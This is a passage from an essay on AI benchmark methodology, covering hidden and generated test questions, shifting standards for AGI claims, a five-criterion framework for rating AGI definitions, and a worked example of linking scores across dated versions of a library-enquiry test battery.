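A published list of questions becomes less useful as a test over time, which is why Burnell and colleagues want unpublished tasks. Defenders of fixed tests can accept this and fix something more general instead. The simplest option is to publish a specification, such as "two-step arithmetic problems about shopping", and draw hidden questions from it.

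Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. FrontierMath had been in use for over a year and a half before Epoch released its major revision. QbitAI reports that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed the problems one by one.

Hendrycks and colleagues fix the task descriptions but let the grader choose the questions. They usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. They recommend rewording a test's questions or using similar new ones to catch models that have trained on it. But a grader who dislikes a result can look for a harder dataset that fits the same description.

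A fixed rule for generating questions leaves less for the grader to decide. The rule could be a puzzle-generating program like the C-test's, as long as developers can't work out how it operates. It could also draw questions from events after a certain date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a security test built from software vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, which OpenAI made because models may have already seen the older vulnerabilities in its usual test. The same rule could supply new questions every three months, and nobody could train on the answers before the vulnerabilities existed.

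Open problems in mathematics are another source of questions without known answers. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all from a website that collects problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each attempt can cost up to $300 and take up to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and four other models solved none.

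The computer check makes the marking extremely reliable, but Bloom chose the problems and calls the choice "very personal and subjective". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, one of his favourite topics. The Lean requirement can also make a model look worse at mathematics than it is, because it may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

All of these methods test abilities that somebody has already thought of. To look for others, a tester could automate the search:

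1. Ask one AI system to invent tasks unlike those in the battery.
2. Give the tasks to the system under test.
3. Use its existing ability profile to predict which tasks it should fail.
4. Have people examine any group of tasks on which it does much better than predicted.

Suppose a system with a low score for visual processing turns out to be excellent at spotting forged signatures. It might have an unlisted ability, or the visual test might have been poor. People would then have to run controls and decide whether the discovery deserves its own heading.

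An automated search can try far more tasks than a committee. But it can miss an ability if it never invents a suitable task, or if nobody can mark the answers. It would probably be better at finding unexpected skills in writing code, which a computer can check, than in comforting people. So a search that finds nothing new doesn't show that a list is complete.

### When the standard keeps moving

Revising a test too readily creates the opposite problem, because no system can ever meet a claim whose scope changes after every success. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AGI as a "constantly moving goalpost", which is one reason they wanted a definite standard. A battery that works like a CAPTCHA would change every time machines passed it, and the ARC-AGI revisions partly follow this pattern.

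FrontierMath has also changed since its release in November 2024. At that time, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought models might not solve the hardest ones for several years. Epoch added Tier 4 in 2025 and has since added collections of open problems. These additions make sense for a benchmark, because easier problems no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

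But suppose a critic said in 2025 that solving Tier 4 would show research-level ability, and now says that only open problems count. Astra scores 97.6% by the first standard and 3% by the second. The critic may have learned something about mathematics since then, but should admit that Astra met the first standard and that the second is new.

One way to check that a revision to a test is fair is to ask whether the reviser would have accepted the same reason if the result had been the opposite. For example, a mistake in a question is a good reason to correct it whether a model passed or failed. But the argument that a task can't require intelligence because a machine can do it applies only when the machine succeeds.

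Standards can also change in the machine's favour. A company can look through hundreds of results, pick out tasks on which its model beats people, and announce that general intelligence means doing well on those tasks. Declaring the tasks beforehand prevents this as well.

### A framework for judging definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI when something important depends on the verdict. Its framework, DAF-AGI, rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, with no total score. The table gives its ratings for the psychometric definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

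| Criterion | What it asks | Psychometric definition |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalisability | Is there a test whose result others could reproduce? | High |
| Generality | Does it require breadth, or success in unfamiliar conditions, in a way nobody can quietly relax afterwards? | High |
| Autonomy | Does it state whether the system must set its own goals? | Partial |
| Reference standard | Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with? | High |
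| Procedural stability | Do old results keep their meaning after a revision? | Partial |

The definition gets only a partial rating for autonomy because it doesn't specify whether doing tasks on request is enough. On stability, Hendrycks and colleagues take the main abilities from a theory they don't control, but they can still change the weights, the adapted tests and the rules about memory.

The high rating for operationalisability seems generous, given that Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different scores. The rating also doesn't mean that the tests are valid for machines, which is a separate, unanswered question in the framework.

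The framework can be applied to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim fails under the psychometric definition because the systems in the 2025 study had serious weaknesses, such as in long-term memory. It can hold under a definition based only on task performance if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. The framework doesn't determine which definition to use. Its evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so the verdict doesn't apply to today's models.

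The framework also records who wrote a definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rules. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why these details matter. According to public reporting, the 2019 terms let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI, although the decision affected Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that the remaining payments would no longer depend on technological milestones.

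The framework is a useful checklist, but one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings. Nobody has yet checked whether other people would assign the same ratings.

### A battery with dated versions

To rate highly on stability, a test needs a standard set in advance, a public record of changes, revisions that apply only to future results, and old scores that people can still interpret. A battery of tests with dated versions can meet all four conditions.

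Suppose a library association wants to track for ten years how well AI systems could run an enquiry desk. It publishes the first version of its test in January 2027.

| Part of the battery | What the association declares in 2027 | What a later version may change |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system handles enquiries as well as an experienced librarian | Nothing, since a different claim needs a different name |
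| Abilities | Understanding requests, finding information, remembering returning visitors, and calming upset ones | It may add an ability, with a separate score |
| Questions | 100 hidden questions, 25 for each ability | It may replace 60 of them and must keep 40 |
| Conditions | The software, memory, time and money each system may use | It may update them if it also tests some systems under the old ones |
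| Pass mark | 90 in total, with at least 20 for each ability | It may raise or lower the mark for future tests only |
| Revisions | Once a year, with published reasons and a review by outsiders | It may correct a faulty question at any time |

Testers need to choose the test conditions as carefully as the questions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two set-ups and recorded scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

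In January 2028 the association replaces 60 questions that have become too easy. System A took the 2027 version and system B takes the new one.

| | The 40 shared questions | The other 60 questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 2027 version | 20 right | 50 right | 70 |
| System B, 2028 version | 30 right | 30 right | 60 |

System B looks worse, but the shared questions suggest that it is better. To estimate how system A would have done on the 2028 version, the association can compare odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones:

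1. On the shared questions, system A's odds are 20/20, or 1, and system B's are 30/10, or 3.
2. On the new questions, system B's odds are 30/30, or 1. The new questions are harder and cut its odds to a third.
3. If they would do the same to system A, its odds on them would be 1/3. This means a success rate of 25%, or 15 right answers out of 60.
4. System A's estimated total on the 2028 version is 20 + 15 = 35, compared with 60 for system B.

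This simple method assumes that questions within each group are about equally difficult, and that the new questions are harder by the same amount for both systems. A real test maker would estimate each question's difficulty separately.

The link also depends on keeping the shared questions secret. Suppose system B got ten of them right only because the answers had leaked. Without the leak, it would have answered 20 of the 40 correctly, the same as system A. The new questions would then seem no harder than the shared ones, and both systems would have an estimated total of 50, so the ten leaked answers would account for all of the apparent progress.

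A good safeguard is to give the new questions to system A as well. The association would need to keep a working copy, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn the model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is easier to keep. First Proof uses entirely new problems each time, so part of the improvement between its June and October rounds could come from an easier set. Its October round included the open-weight model Kimi K3, and running that model again in January 2027 would help show whether the difficulty has changed.

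Epoch AI could use shared questions for FrontierMath, since 31 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems went into the second version without correction. It has also shown how to handle mistakes between versions. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two in January 2026. Epoch re-marked the old answers to fix a marking error, and after fixing the wording of a problem, it gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

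A measure can also combine many tests, so that it keeps working when one of them saturates. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's combined index put Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The index still separates the models, but their order depends on which tests it includes, since Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164 on software engineering.

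Shared questions can't link scores for an ability that the earlier version didn't test. If the library association adds sign language in 2029, the 2027 results won't show how well system A would have understood a deaf visitor. The association can test system A on sign language if it still has a copy. Otherwise, it should leave that score blank and compare the two systems only on the original four abilities.
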